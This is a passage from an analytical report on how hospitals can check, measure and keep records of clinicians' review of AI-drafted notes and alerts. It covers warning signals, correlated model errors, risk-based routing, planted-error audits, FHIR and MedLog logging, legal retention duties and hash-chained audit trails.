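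That argument is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that the links help clinicians catch more errors. Becker's Hospital Review reports that NYU Langone is planning a randomised trial of the drafting tool, which will measure note quality and the time clinicians spend on notes. If every doctor who gets the tool also gets the links, the trial will not isolate their effect. To isolate it, the trial would need to give some doctors drafts with links and others the same drafts without them.

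Links from statements in a letter to their sources in the chart should help most with unsupported additions, because an invented symptom will have either no source or one that doesn't mention it. They help less with altered meanings. If the model expands "MS" wrongly, the link leads to a note that contains "MS", and a hurried doctor may take that as confirmation. Links don't help with omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To help catch these, software could list the chart entries that no statement in the letter cites. Most of these entries would be routine, so the software would have to rank them, and it could rank an important one too low.

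Opening 50 links at ten seconds each takes more than eight minutes. Most doctors will open only a few, probably for the statements they already doubt, so errors that sound plausible will still be more likely to be missed. A link may even make an unchecked statement look verified.

### Warning signals on doubtful outputs

Doctors who can't check every output could catch more errors if the screen marked the ones most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, tests this idea. An earlier trial by the same group found that planted errors misled physicians with AI training.

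A new trial randomised 72 physicians trained to use language models. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This rating averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

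The interval includes both a trivial gain and a very large one. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, it would amount to about 15 points on each. But the signals may also have helped on the sound cases by reassuring physicians who would otherwise have rejected good advice. Because the physicians got the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating together, the result doesn't separate their effects.

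Physicians saw the signals only if they opened the recommendation panel. Consulting the AI was optional in the earlier trial too, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants used ChatGPT. Physicians who don't look at the advice won't see a warning attached to it, but they don't need the warning either.

In the registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light is red if the models' average confidence in a recommendation is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. The three models rating the recommendations are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Unless the researchers changed this later, one of them was also the model that gave the advice.

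That overlap may not have mattered much here, because GPT-5.1 was rating errors that researchers had inserted. In ordinary use, the model produces the errors itself, and whatever led it to produce them also makes it more likely to rate them as correct. Warning signals may therefore work better in a trial with planted errors than on a ward.

### When the checking models share the error

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so using models from several companies as raters does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on standard tests. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models were more alike in their errors, so replacing the raters with better ones may make the remaining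 mistakes harder to detect.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer. An attractive wrong answer should mislead models in much the same way in medicine.

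Suppose three checking models each miss 20% of the errors in a set of drafts. Only 0.8% of the errors would get past all three if their misses were independent, but 20% would if they all missed the same errors.

A green light on a wrong draft can be worse than no light, because the doctor relaxes. Suppose she catches 60% of errors without lights, 90% when the light is red and 30% when it is green. If 80 of 100 errors get a red light, she catches 72 of those and six of the other 20. That makes 78, compared with 60 without lights. If the models miss more of the same errors and only 50 get a red light, she catches 45 of those and 15 of the other 50, which makes 60, the same as without lights. Of the 40 errors she then misses, 35 are ones the screen marked as safe.

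Checks that do not rely on a language model's judgement are less exposed to this. A simple program can compare the drug list in a letter with the pharmacy's dispensing record and flag every difference. It would not understand the apixaban line, but its result would not depend on how plausible the model's version looked. The doctor would have to deal with false alarms, because many differences will have innocent explanations.

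### How MASAI divided the reading

Breast screening offers the best evidence that a service can give some cases less review without harming patients. In standard European double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on the images.

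*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. For every 100 women, that means 90 readings for those with one reader and 20 for the 10 with two, a total of 110 instead of the 200 needed if every examination were read twice. This 45% reduction is close to the 44.2% the researchers measured.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to test whether AI screening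 is no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result supports that claim. AusDoc reported in its headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers, but the trial did not establish a reduction.

MASAI both moved radiologists' time to the riskiest mammograms and gave them marks to look at, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed to the higher detection. A radiologist still read every mammogram, including those with a score of 1.

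Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would happen if nobody read the lowest-risk examinations, the 56.7% that the software tagged as normal. The German programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the group without AI, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read every examination. It would also have recalled 15% fewer women for further tests.

If radiologists had not read the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group, they would have missed the 20 cancers they found there. At the average of 39 seconds per examination, one radiologist needs about 84 hours of reading for every cancer found, and double reading doubles that time. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 of the women whose examinations were tagged as normal. Some health services would consider this much reading and this many recalls reasonable for finding 20 cancers, and others would not.

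Radiologists may already have been reading the tagged examinations less carefully. In the AI group, where they could see the tag, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal. In the control group, where the software computed the tag but did not display it, they found 2.3. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, so the gap may have another cause. But it is consistent with automation bias, and it suggests that a routing label can weaken review.

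### Sampling, routing and the errors nobody sees

A common objection to clinician review is that it can't keep up. Fully checking 1,000 discharge letters at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. If a hospital has only 17 hours, its clinicians can fully check 200 letters or glance at all 1,000 for one minute each. The table assumes that 100 of the 1,000 letters contain one error each, that a full check catches 80% of errors and a glance catches 30%, and that a risk score can select 200 letters containing 70 of the errors.

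| Use of the 17 hours | Errors corrected | Errors read but missed | Errors nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at all 1,000 letters | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Full check of 200 random letters | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Full check of the 200 riskiest letters | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On these assumptions, the objection is correct that checking everything is a poor use of the time, since routing by risk corrects nearly twice as many errors. This result depends on how well the risk score predicts errors. Developers could train and test MASAI's software against confirmed cancers, but few hospitals have a comparable record of which discharge letters were wrong. A cruder rule, such as fully checking every letter that changes a blood thinner or insulin, at least directs attention to the errors that do the most harm.

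Random sampling does little for patients, but it measures the overall error rate. The hospital finds 16 errors in a sample of 200 letters, allows for the 20% of errors that a full check misses, and estimates that 10% of all letters contain errors.

Routing corrects more errors but leaves the rest undetected. In the last row, 30 errors are in letters that no reviewer opens, so the hospital has no record of them. If the model gets worse at something the score doesn't cover, such as follow-up appointments, the count of corrected errors may not change. The remedy is to review a random sample of the low-risk letters as well. If 800 such letters contain 30 errors, a sample of 100 should contain about four, of which a full check would find three. Checking the sample takes another eight hours. If the reviewers found no errors in it, up to about 3% of the low-risk letters could still be faulty, even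 if a full check caught every error.

Even then, reviewers can't catch some errors. To find patients whom sepsis software missed, the hospital has to sample patients instead of alerts, or work backwards from those who later developed sepsis. MASAI's researchers could work backwards because missed breast cancers are eventually diagnosed and recorded. A line missing from a discharge letter often leaves no such record, since the family doctor may never learn, for example, that anyone wanted an X-ray.

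### Planting errors in a working service

A hospital can estimate its catch rate by planting errors in real drafts and counting how many its doctors remove. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. A usable estimate for each type of error would need perhaps 50 planted errors of that type.

The danger is obvious, since a planted error that a doctor misses could reach a patient. A hospital would need several safeguards:

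- The software holds every letter with a planted error and cannot release it while the error is there.
- When the doctor tries to sign, the screen shows her the planted error, whether or not she caught it.
- A named person with the list of planted errors confirms that each one has gone.
- The stored versions label the planted text, so that nobody later counts it as the model's mistake.
- The hospital leaves out urgent discharges, where even a short delay could do harm.

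Doctors should know that the hospital plants errors, though not when. Knowing this will make them somewhat more careful, which is good for patients but raises the measured catch rate above what it was before. Frequent planting strengthens this effect, so a hospital might plant an error in one of every 50 or 100 letters. It should use mistakes the model has really made, because invented ones tend to be too easy to catch. The catch rate for wild hallucinations is a poor guide to how often doctors catch wrong abbreviations. If managers use the results to discipline individual doctors, those doctors will probably hunt for planted errors and neglect the rest of the letter.

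A separate practice queue of old drafts with planted errors avoids putting current patients' letters at risk. However, the doctors know they are being tested and have never met the patients.

### Blinded re-review and the two-reviewer estimate

A hospital can also measure its catch rate without planting errors. It gives a second clinician the model's original drafts for a random sample of signed letters, along with the charts. She marks every error she finds without seeing the first doctor's changes. The hospital then checks which of those errors remain in the signed letters. The physicians who examined Penda's records did something similar, but the 1,000 outputs they judged for safety were all red alerts, so they could not tell from them what the software had failed to flag.

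If the second clinician finds 24 errors and the first doctor had corrected 18 of them, the first doctor's estimated catch rate is 18 / 24, or 75%. The second clinician doesn't need to find every error, as long as the ones she finds are a fair sample of all the errors present.

On the same condition, the hospital can estimate how many errors there were. Suppose the first doctor found 30 errors in total. The second clinician found 18 of those 30, so her catch rate is 60%. If her 24 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 40. The general formula is

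errors found by the first × errors found by the second / errors found by both = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The two reviewers found 36 different errors between them, leaving about four that neither found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, and they seldom are. Suppose the letters contained another 20 errors that neither reviewer could have noticed, because the chart was wrong. The counts would still be 30, 24 and 18 and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60 and the first doctor's catch rate 50%. The estimate comes out too high if the reviewers specialise in different things, such as a pharmacist who finds mostly drug errors and a ward doctor who finds mostly missing tests, because they share few findings.

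Counting each type of error separately removes part of the bias. Suppose two reviewers have the catch rates from the paediatric trial, and the notes contain 22 additions and 22 abbreviations. Each reviewer would find 24 of the 44 errors, and about 16 of those would be the same. The formula then gives a total of 35 errors instead of 44. It gives the correct 22 for each type when applied to additions and abbreviations separately.

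Planted errors can show how much bias is left in the estimate. If the hospital planted 20 errors and the two-reviewer formula estimates that there were only 14, the reviewers are overlooking the same ones. The formula then probably underestimates the number of the model's own errors too.

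## What the audit trail records

A second clinician can re-review last month's letters only if the hospital's software has kept the model's original drafts and the charts as they stood when the doctors signed. "Audit trail" can refer to any of four records, which hospitals often keep in separate systems.

| Record | What a reader can find out | Example from the pneumonia letter |
|---|---|---|
| Access log of the health record system | Who opened, changed or printed a record, and when | The ward doctor opened the draft at 09:32 |
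| Version history of the document | What the text was at a given time | From 09:40 to 11:15 the line was "Apixaban: stopped" |
| Provenance of a piece of data | Where it came from and who was responsible | The consultant wrote the restart date, using a chart entry about a pause |
| Log of the model call | What the software sent to the model and what came back | The model received the admission drug list but not the note about the bleeding |

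The last example would explain the model's mistake. The hospital has to fix the step that gathers chart entries if the model never received the note, but needs a better prompt or a different model if it did. The access log and the version history would be the same in both cases, and the provenance would differ only if the software listed everything it gave the model.

Access logs exist mainly for security, for example to catch an employee who looks up a neighbour's test results. Specification E2147, from the standards body ASTM, covers these logs and a permanent record of disclosures to people outside the organisation. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) points out that access logs do not capture the use of AI models. Even a complete access log therefore does not show what a hospital's models received.

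### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general model of provenance with three parts. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed content, such as version 2 of the letter. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities, as when the ward doctor edits version 1 to produce version 2. An *agent* bears some responsibility for the activity. Software can be an agent, so the model that wrote the draft can be recorded as one.

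Hospital systems exchange much of their data in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format that the standards organisation HL7 maintains. FHIR calls its units of data *resources*, and two of these, Provenance and AuditEvent, record activity. According to HL7's *Resource Provenance*, a Provenance record describes an activity that created, revised, deleted or signed a version of something. An AuditEvent record covers the use of data and all other activity, such as reading a chart, logging in or changing a setting. Under HL7's scheme for the life of a health record, every event gets an AuditEvent, and new or updated content also gets a Provenance record.

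The application that makes a change prepares the Provenance record, while the server that responds often writes the AuditEvent. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* recommends that every application involved in an event log it, even though this produces duplicates. If the ward computer has logged an edit and the server has not, the mismatch may indicate a security problem.

One Provenance record can correspond to many audit events. *Provenance vs Audit* (2016) gives the example of a clinician who orders a procedure after reviewing many parts of a patient's record. The audit log lists every part she opened, but the Provenance record points only to the evidence she considered important. Somebody has to select that evidence, because software can log that the ward doctor opened twelve chart entries but cannot identify which one changed her mind unless she links that entry to her correction.

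### The apixaban line as a sequence of entries

The apixaban line in the pneumonia letter went through three versions before the ward doctor signed it on March 7. The table gives the main entries up to her signature but leaves out the AuditEvents that accompany each change.

| Time | Record type | Agent | Activity | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | Provenance | Drafting software | Create | Letter version 1, from the admission drug list |
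| 09:32 | AuditEvent | Ward doctor | Read | Letter version 1 |
| 09:36 | AuditEvent | Ward doctor | Read | Note of March 3 about the bleeding |
| 09:40 | Provenance | Ward doctor | Revise | Letter version 2, from version 1 and the bleeding note |
| 11:02 | AuditEvent | Pharmacist | Read | Letter version 2 and the chart entry about the pause |
| 11:15 | Provenance | Consultant | Revise | Letter version 3, from version 2 and the chart entry about the pause |
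| 11:20 | Provenance | Ward doctor | Sign | Letter version 3 |

In FHIR's own terms, the 09:40 entry would look roughly like this:

- **target:** letter, version 2
- **occurred:** March 7, 09:40
- **agent:** the ward doctor
- **entity, with the role "revision":** letter, version 1
- **entity, with the role "source":** note of March 3 about the bleeding
- **why:** "Coughed up blood on March 3"

The free-text "why" element is new in the draft of FHIR Release 6, so a hospital using Release 5, the current version, has to keep the doctor's reason somewhere else.

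The pharmacist spotted the ward doctor's mistake, but the sequence records him only as reading two documents. FHIR allows several agents in one Provenance record, so the software could list him with the consultant in the 11:15 record. It could also store his objection as a separate entity.

A FHIR Provenance record must have a target and an agent, but its sources are optional. An entry that lists only a letter (the target) and the software that drafted it (the agent) is valid, even though it omits everything the model read. A hospital buying a product with "FHIR provenance" should ask which optional elements the product fills in.

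References also need version numbers. HL7 requires them wherever versions matter, but it does not require every system to keep versions. If the 11:20 entry points to "the letter" instead of version 3, anyone who follows the link after March 13 will find version 4, which the consultant wrote after the second bleed and the ward doctor never signed. The standard elements point to a whole resource, such as a letter. To track one sentence in it, like the medication line, the software has to store that sentence as a separate resource or use an extension.

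### MedLog's nine fields

FHIR records can list a model as an agent, but they have no standard fields for a prompt or a retrieved passage. Noori and colleagues propose a protocol called MedLog to fill this gap. They modelled it on syslog, which computers and network devices have long used to send event messages to a central server. MedLog creates one record each time software calls a model, whether a clinician, a scheduled job or another model triggered the call.

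| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, event identifier, server and protocol version |
| Model instance | The model and its version, with links to its documentation |
| User identity | The process that called the model and, if known, the person behind it |
| Target identity | The patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output |
| Inputs | Prompts, instructions and data, or pointers to large files such as scans |
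| Internal artifacts | Retrieved passages, reasoning traces and uncertainty estimates (optional) |
| Outputs | What the model produced for patients or clinicians |
| Outcomes | Later clinical actions and results |
| User feedback | Ratings and comments |

The record is made up of a series of messages. When the software asks for a draft of the pneumonia letter at 08:10, it sends the first five fields straight away, so a record exists even if the model crashes. Later messages add the retrieved chart entries and the finished draft. If the ward doctor rates the draft at 09:40, a feedback message adds her rating. When the patient bleeds again on March 12, the hospital can send an outcome message. Each message has its own identifier and can carry the identifier of the event it extends. The server accepts each message once and does not overwrite it.

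That outcome message is difficult to link because the patient took apixaban on the consultant's instructions in version 3, not the model's in version 1. A plain link from the draft to the bleed would mislead an analyst. Noori and colleagues recommend recording how strong each link is. A clinician's statement that the patient acted on the model's advice is stronger evidence than the two events happening close together.

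The protocol is still immature. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, at version 0.0.1, makes both linking identifiers optional, so a server could accept an outcome that isn't linked to any model call. It also requires a target in the opening message, although the paper allows models without one. Hospitals would have to settle such details before they could combine their logs.

### First-hour alarms in Bern

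Noori and colleagues describe four pilots:

| Place | What the model did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted worsening tetanus from a pulse sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extracted data for a report on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

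The Bern model, BEACON, recalculated each patient's risk every five minutes, which produced 288 records per patient per day. The total number of records corresponds to an average of about 88 hours of monitoring per patient.

Clinicians in Bern had complained that alarms were frequent just after patients arrived, and 16.5% of all alarms in the log did come in the first hour after admission. The early alarm rate was about the same in patients who later deteriorated and in those who stayed stable, so these alarms did little to distinguish the two groups. Physicians are also usually at the bedside during that hour already, so the hospital stopped notifying them of first-hour alerts. Noori and colleagues report no results from after the change, so it is unclear whether it reduced the burden on staff or delayed care for anyone.

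The same records revealed a problem that nobody at the bedside had noticed. BEACON uses laboratory results, including lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, its average risk estimate was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors could have mistaken a score that fell because the data were out of date for a sign of recovery. An earlier test on historical data found only a minor effect, but it excluded the time points with missing measurements, where the problem is worst.

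The researchers could find this fault because they had stored the age of each laboratory result with the prediction. A log of predictions alone would have contained only falling scores. This is a good reason to log inputs, even when they take up far more space than outputs.

Lactate testing also became more common after alarms. In the four hours after a circulatory alarm, 74% of patients' records showed a new test, compared with 60% in similar periods without one. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the doctor may have noticed the patient getting worse at the same time as the model detected it. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations using the log.

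### The other three pilots

Because its log gave each prediction a time and a place, the New York team could later match the records to an archive of severe weather. The model was already fairly weak. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who attended, it ranked the first as riskier 64.6% of the time. On stormy or very hot days, this figure fell by up to 8.4 percentage points.

In San Diego, the software asked a language model each question seven times and took the most common answer. The log kept all seven answers, so it showed disagreements that a log of only the final answers would have missed. Pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but on whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, at least one of the seven answers differed for 36.6% of patients.

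In the Vietnamese pilot, the software created a MedLog record only when the model's estimated probability of severe tetanus passed 50% and it raised an alert. Clinicians could judge whether those alerts were justified, and they annotated 1,105 of the 3,406 records. But without an alert there was no record, so the log alone can't be used to count the deteriorations the model missed.

Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) somewhat overstates the results of these pilots when it describes the protocol as "validated". Four teams collected useful records and found faults in their models, which is encouraging. But each team adapted the protocol to its own systems, so the pilots are weak evidence that hospitals could pool their logs. None of the models drafted text for a clinician to edit and sign, so nobody has yet tried MedLog on anything like the pneumonia letter.

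### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose the patient's family asks in May why the first draft told him to continue apixaban and how the instruction changed. To reconstruct what happened, the hospital needs:

- the exact version of the model and of the software that ran it
- the version of the prompt, including standing instructions that the doctor never saw
- the settings, such as how randomly the model chose its words and any rule for withholding an output
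- the chart entries that the software retrieved, as they read at 08:10
- the model's output before anyone edited it
- the screen as the ward doctor saw it
- each reviewer's changes and reasons, and the version that the ward doctor signed

appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and users' changes, which covers only part of this list.

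Hospitals are likely to forget to record what was on the clinician's screen. After the change in Bern, BEACON could still raise an alarm in a patient's first hour, but the physician did not receive it. If the log held only the alarm, a later reader might conclude that the physician had ignored it. The MedLog specification helps by having a separate message for content shown to a person, but a stored letter does not show whether the medication list was open on the doctor's screen or hidden behind a button. A screenshot of every review would settle this, but would take a lot of storage and raise serious privacy concerns. Storing the version of the screen design, the data it displayed and the panels the doctor opened would reduce both problems.

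To save space, the Bern team stored pointers to cells in the hospital's database instead of copying the values. If a laboratory later corrects a result, a pointer to the current value leads to a number that the model never received. The pointer has to identify the version of the value, or the log has to contain a copy.

MedLog has no separate field for a reviewer's edits. A hospital could store them under feedback or outcomes, but a pointer to the letter's version history would be simpler. Vendors can retire a model within months, which is another reason to store its output.

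### Storage, privacy and sampling

Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would produce gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day. Language models add to this because one request can trigger many calls. The San Diego system made a median of 63 per patient. Hospitals can compress repeated material, such as a prompt reused for thousands of letters, and delete detailed traces sooner than short summaries. Logging should run in the background so that a slow log server does not delay an alarm.

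Summaries can be enough to detect some faults. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, monitors the data going into a model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023 its system detected a shift in one blood test, and staff traced it to a new testing kit that laboratories had adopted in March. Clalit found the problem without waiting for patients' outcomes. In a simulation, the change altered about 1% of patients' risk scores by more than one percentage point after 18 months. But a monthly summary would not help the family asking about one letter.

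Detailed logs also create a second copy of the most sensitive parts of the chart, along with a record of how each clinician works. Hospitals need to restrict access to them at least as tightly as access to the chart. The logs also pose a risk to vendors because someone with enough logged inputs and outputs could imitate a proprietary model or work out whose data it was trained on.

Noori and colleagues suggest that the patient's record include AI outputs that influence care, but that the log stay outside the legal medical record. Keeping the log separate would reduce exposure, but it could also make the log harder for patients to obtain, since American patients' legal right of access covers a defined set of records. They also propose letting patients download traces of the AI interactions that shaped their care. A hospital would have to decide whether reducing exposure or giving patients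 access matters more.

Sampling saves space, but a random sample works badly for rare groups. In New York, the model predicted that 31.7% of evening appointments would be missed, but patients missed 58.5%. Evening appointments were only 2,122 of the 2.9 million records. A 1% sample would have contained about 21 of them, too few to measure that gap well.

Hospitals can instead keep detailed records when something looks risky, such as a low confidence score or a change to a patient's blood thinner, but they will then learn most about problems they already expect. Neither approach is reliable on its own for reconstructing what happened with a particular letter. If a hospital keeps full traces for a random 5% of letters, there is a 95% chance that it has none for the letter a family asks about. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of every call, plus full traces for high-risk letters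 and a random sample of the rest. These records would not cover a doctor who pastes a patient's history into a chatbot on her own phone.

### Legal duties to keep records

European and American rules require different records from different organisations.

| Rule | Who must comply | Duty | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Logging must be possible throughout the system's lifetime |
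| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers, for logs under their control | Keep the automatic logs | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers such as hospitals, for logs under their control | Keep the automatic logs | At least six months |
| US, 21 CFR Part 11 | Organisations keeping electronic records that FDA rules require | Keep a time-stamped audit trail of changes | As long as the underlying record |
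| US, HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.312(b) | Most healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | Record and examine activity in systems with patient data | No period stated |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves most of the log's contents to the provider. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logged events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after the product is on the market, and letting the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. For a medical device, it does not mention prompts, retrieved passages or a reviewer's edits.

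Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is short for medicine. If the hospital deleted its logs at the minimum, the record of the March 7 draft could be gone on September 7, before many patients would think of complaining. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide to a software product, gives the period as ten years for high-risk systems. That figure seems to be taken by mistake from Article 18, which requires providers to keep technical documentation, not logs, for ten years.

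The EU duties start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The duty of human oversight starts on the same dates. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that this year's amendments left AI medical devices in the high-risk class. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments also clarified a grace period in Article 111(2), under which systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Software that only drafts letters may fall outside these duties if it is not a medical device and its use is not one that the Act lists directly.

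The American rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, is more specific about the audit trail. Software must automatically record the date and time when a user creates, modifies or deletes a record, and a change must not obscure the earlier content. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time of signing and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. These requirements are close to what the pneumonia letter needs, but the rule binds mainly drug and device makers and people running clinical trials for them. It covers records that other FDA regulations require and electronic records submitted to the agency. An ordinary discharge letter is neither, though data taken from it for a drug trial could come under the rule.

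HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to nearly all American hospitals. Its audit-control rule requires them to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data, and another provision requires them to review those records regularly. Contractors that handle patient data for a hospital, such as the company running its drafting software, have the same duties. But the rule concerns the security of patient data and doesn't specify what a log entry must contain, so a hospital could probably comply by logging who opened and changed each chart, without keeping the model's prompt or its first draft.

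## What the audit trail can and cannot prove

Suppose nobody took the chest X-ray missing from the pneumonia letter, and a year later doctors find a tumour it might have shown. The man's family claims nobody checked the letter. The hospital replies that a doctor reviewed it, and produces a log entry showing that she signed version 3 at 11:20 on March 7. The entry is accurate, but "reviewed" could mean anything from pressing a button to comparing every line with the chart.

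### From a signature to a correct letter

People rest at least seven different claims on an entry like this one, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This account signed | A login record and an electronic signature | A colleague used her unlocked computer |
| She signed at this time | A server clock that staff cannot reset | She may have made the decision hours earlier |
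| She signed this version | A hash of the signed text that matches the stored version | Her screen may have shown an older one |
| The text was on her screen | A log of what the software displayed and how far she scrolled | She may have been looking at her phone |
| She read it | Viewing time, opened sources, edits | She may have read only the part she edited |
| She understood it | A reason in her own words | The reason may fit one line and no other |
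| She was right | The chart, an independent reviewer or the later outcome | The chart may be wrong |

Software can record the first four claims directly, if the hospital has set it up to. A badge or fingerprint check at signing makes it harder for a colleague to sign from her account. MedLog's message for displayed content would help with the fourth.

A log can hold only indirect evidence that a doctor read and understood a document. A specific correction is probably the best such evidence. The ward doctor opened the note about the bleeding at 09:36, and at 09:40 she changed the apixaban line and gave the bleeding as her reason. Those entries would be hard to explain if she had read neither document. But she had misunderstood the chart, which recorded a pause, and her correction was wrong. The entries are also no evidence that she read the part of the letter about follow-up.

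A doctor can also approve a correct draft without reading it, because most drafts are correct. A record of her behaviour, however detailed, therefore cannot establish that a letter is correct; somebody has to compare the letter with the chart.

### A hash chain with three entries

All seven claims depend on no one having altered the log. In a *hash chain*, the software computes each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash, so a change to one entry affects the hashes of all later entries.

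A toy version of the hash is easy to work out by hand. Each letter's value is its place in the alphabet (a = 1, z = 26). The hash function adds the entry's letter values to seven times the previous hash and keeps the last three digits. The three entries below record the status of apixaban in the first three versions of the letter.

| Entry | Text | Sum of letters | 7 × previous hash | Stored hash |
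|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | continue | 101 | 0 | 101 |
| 2 | stopped | 95 | 707 | 802 |
| 3 | paused | 66 | 5,614 | 680 |

Suppose someone wants to hide the ward doctor's mistake and changes entry 2 to "paused". An inspector who recomputes its hash gets 66 + 707 = 773, which does not match the stored 802. The forger can replace 802 with 773, but then entry 3 fails the check, because 66 + 7 × 773 = 5,477, which gives 477 instead of the stored 680. He then has to replace that hash and every one after it.

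In the toy version, any rearrangement of the letters in "paused" gives the same hash. Real systems use a much stronger function, such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. They also include the time, the author and the rest of the entry in what they hash.

But an operator who controls the whole log can quickly recompute the hash for every entry. Once he changes 802 to 773 and 680 to 477, the chain is consistent again, and an inspector who has only the log finds no fault. The inspector can detect the forgery only if an outside party holds a copy of the old final hash, 680. That party doesn't need to see any patient data. Hashes are also all the same length, whereas the size of an ordinary log record can reveal something about its content. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) gives the example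 of a large record that may correspond to a scan or a long clinical note.

The more often the hospital sends out the latest hash, the less time a forger has to rebuild the chain unnoticed. After the ward doctor signs at 11:20, the forger has 12 hours and 40 minutes if the hospital sends the hash at midnight, or 40 minutes if it sends one every hour on the hour. The outside copy shows only that something has changed. To find out what the entry used to contain, the hospital needs a backup that the forger could not reach.

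### ClinGuard's ledger

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for AI agents that arrange care, for example by sending a patient's referral to a nursing facility. Separate software checks each action the agent proposes and approves it, sends it back for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person. The software then writes a ledger entry containing hashes of the patient data the agent used, the proposal, the verdict and the resulting action, along with the previous entry's hash and the software's digital signature. The full decision record is stored elsewhere, and the hashes cannot restore it if someone deletes it.

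The hash chain in Wu and colleagues' ledger reveals later edits. But they acknowledge that, because the ledger stays inside one hospital, the chain alone does not stop a privileged insider from deleting the latest entries or replacing both the records and the tool that verifies them. They therefore require the hospital to publish the latest hash to an outside witness periodically, keep the ledger on storage that nobody can overwrite, and give its oversight staff a read-only copy. The digital signatures add little protection against an insider who also controls the signing key.

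The evidence for ClinGuard comes from stored and synthetic patient records, not from live care. On the researchers' test machine, the software verified a chain of 100,000 entries in 0.66 seconds, so the time required is not a good reason to skip the check. The researchers injected five kinds of fault, but none was an attack on the ledger itself. Three of the five authors have applied for a patent on the methods.

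Some designs share the hashes among several organisations. *Scrybe* (2021), a framework for clinical trials, stores them on a blockchain that every participant copies, so no single operator can rebuild the chain without the others noticing. Wu and colleagues think this is justified only where the parties have no common administrator, such as a hospital and an insurer. For a single hospital's discharge letters, one reliable outside witness gives most of the same protection.

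### Events that leave no break

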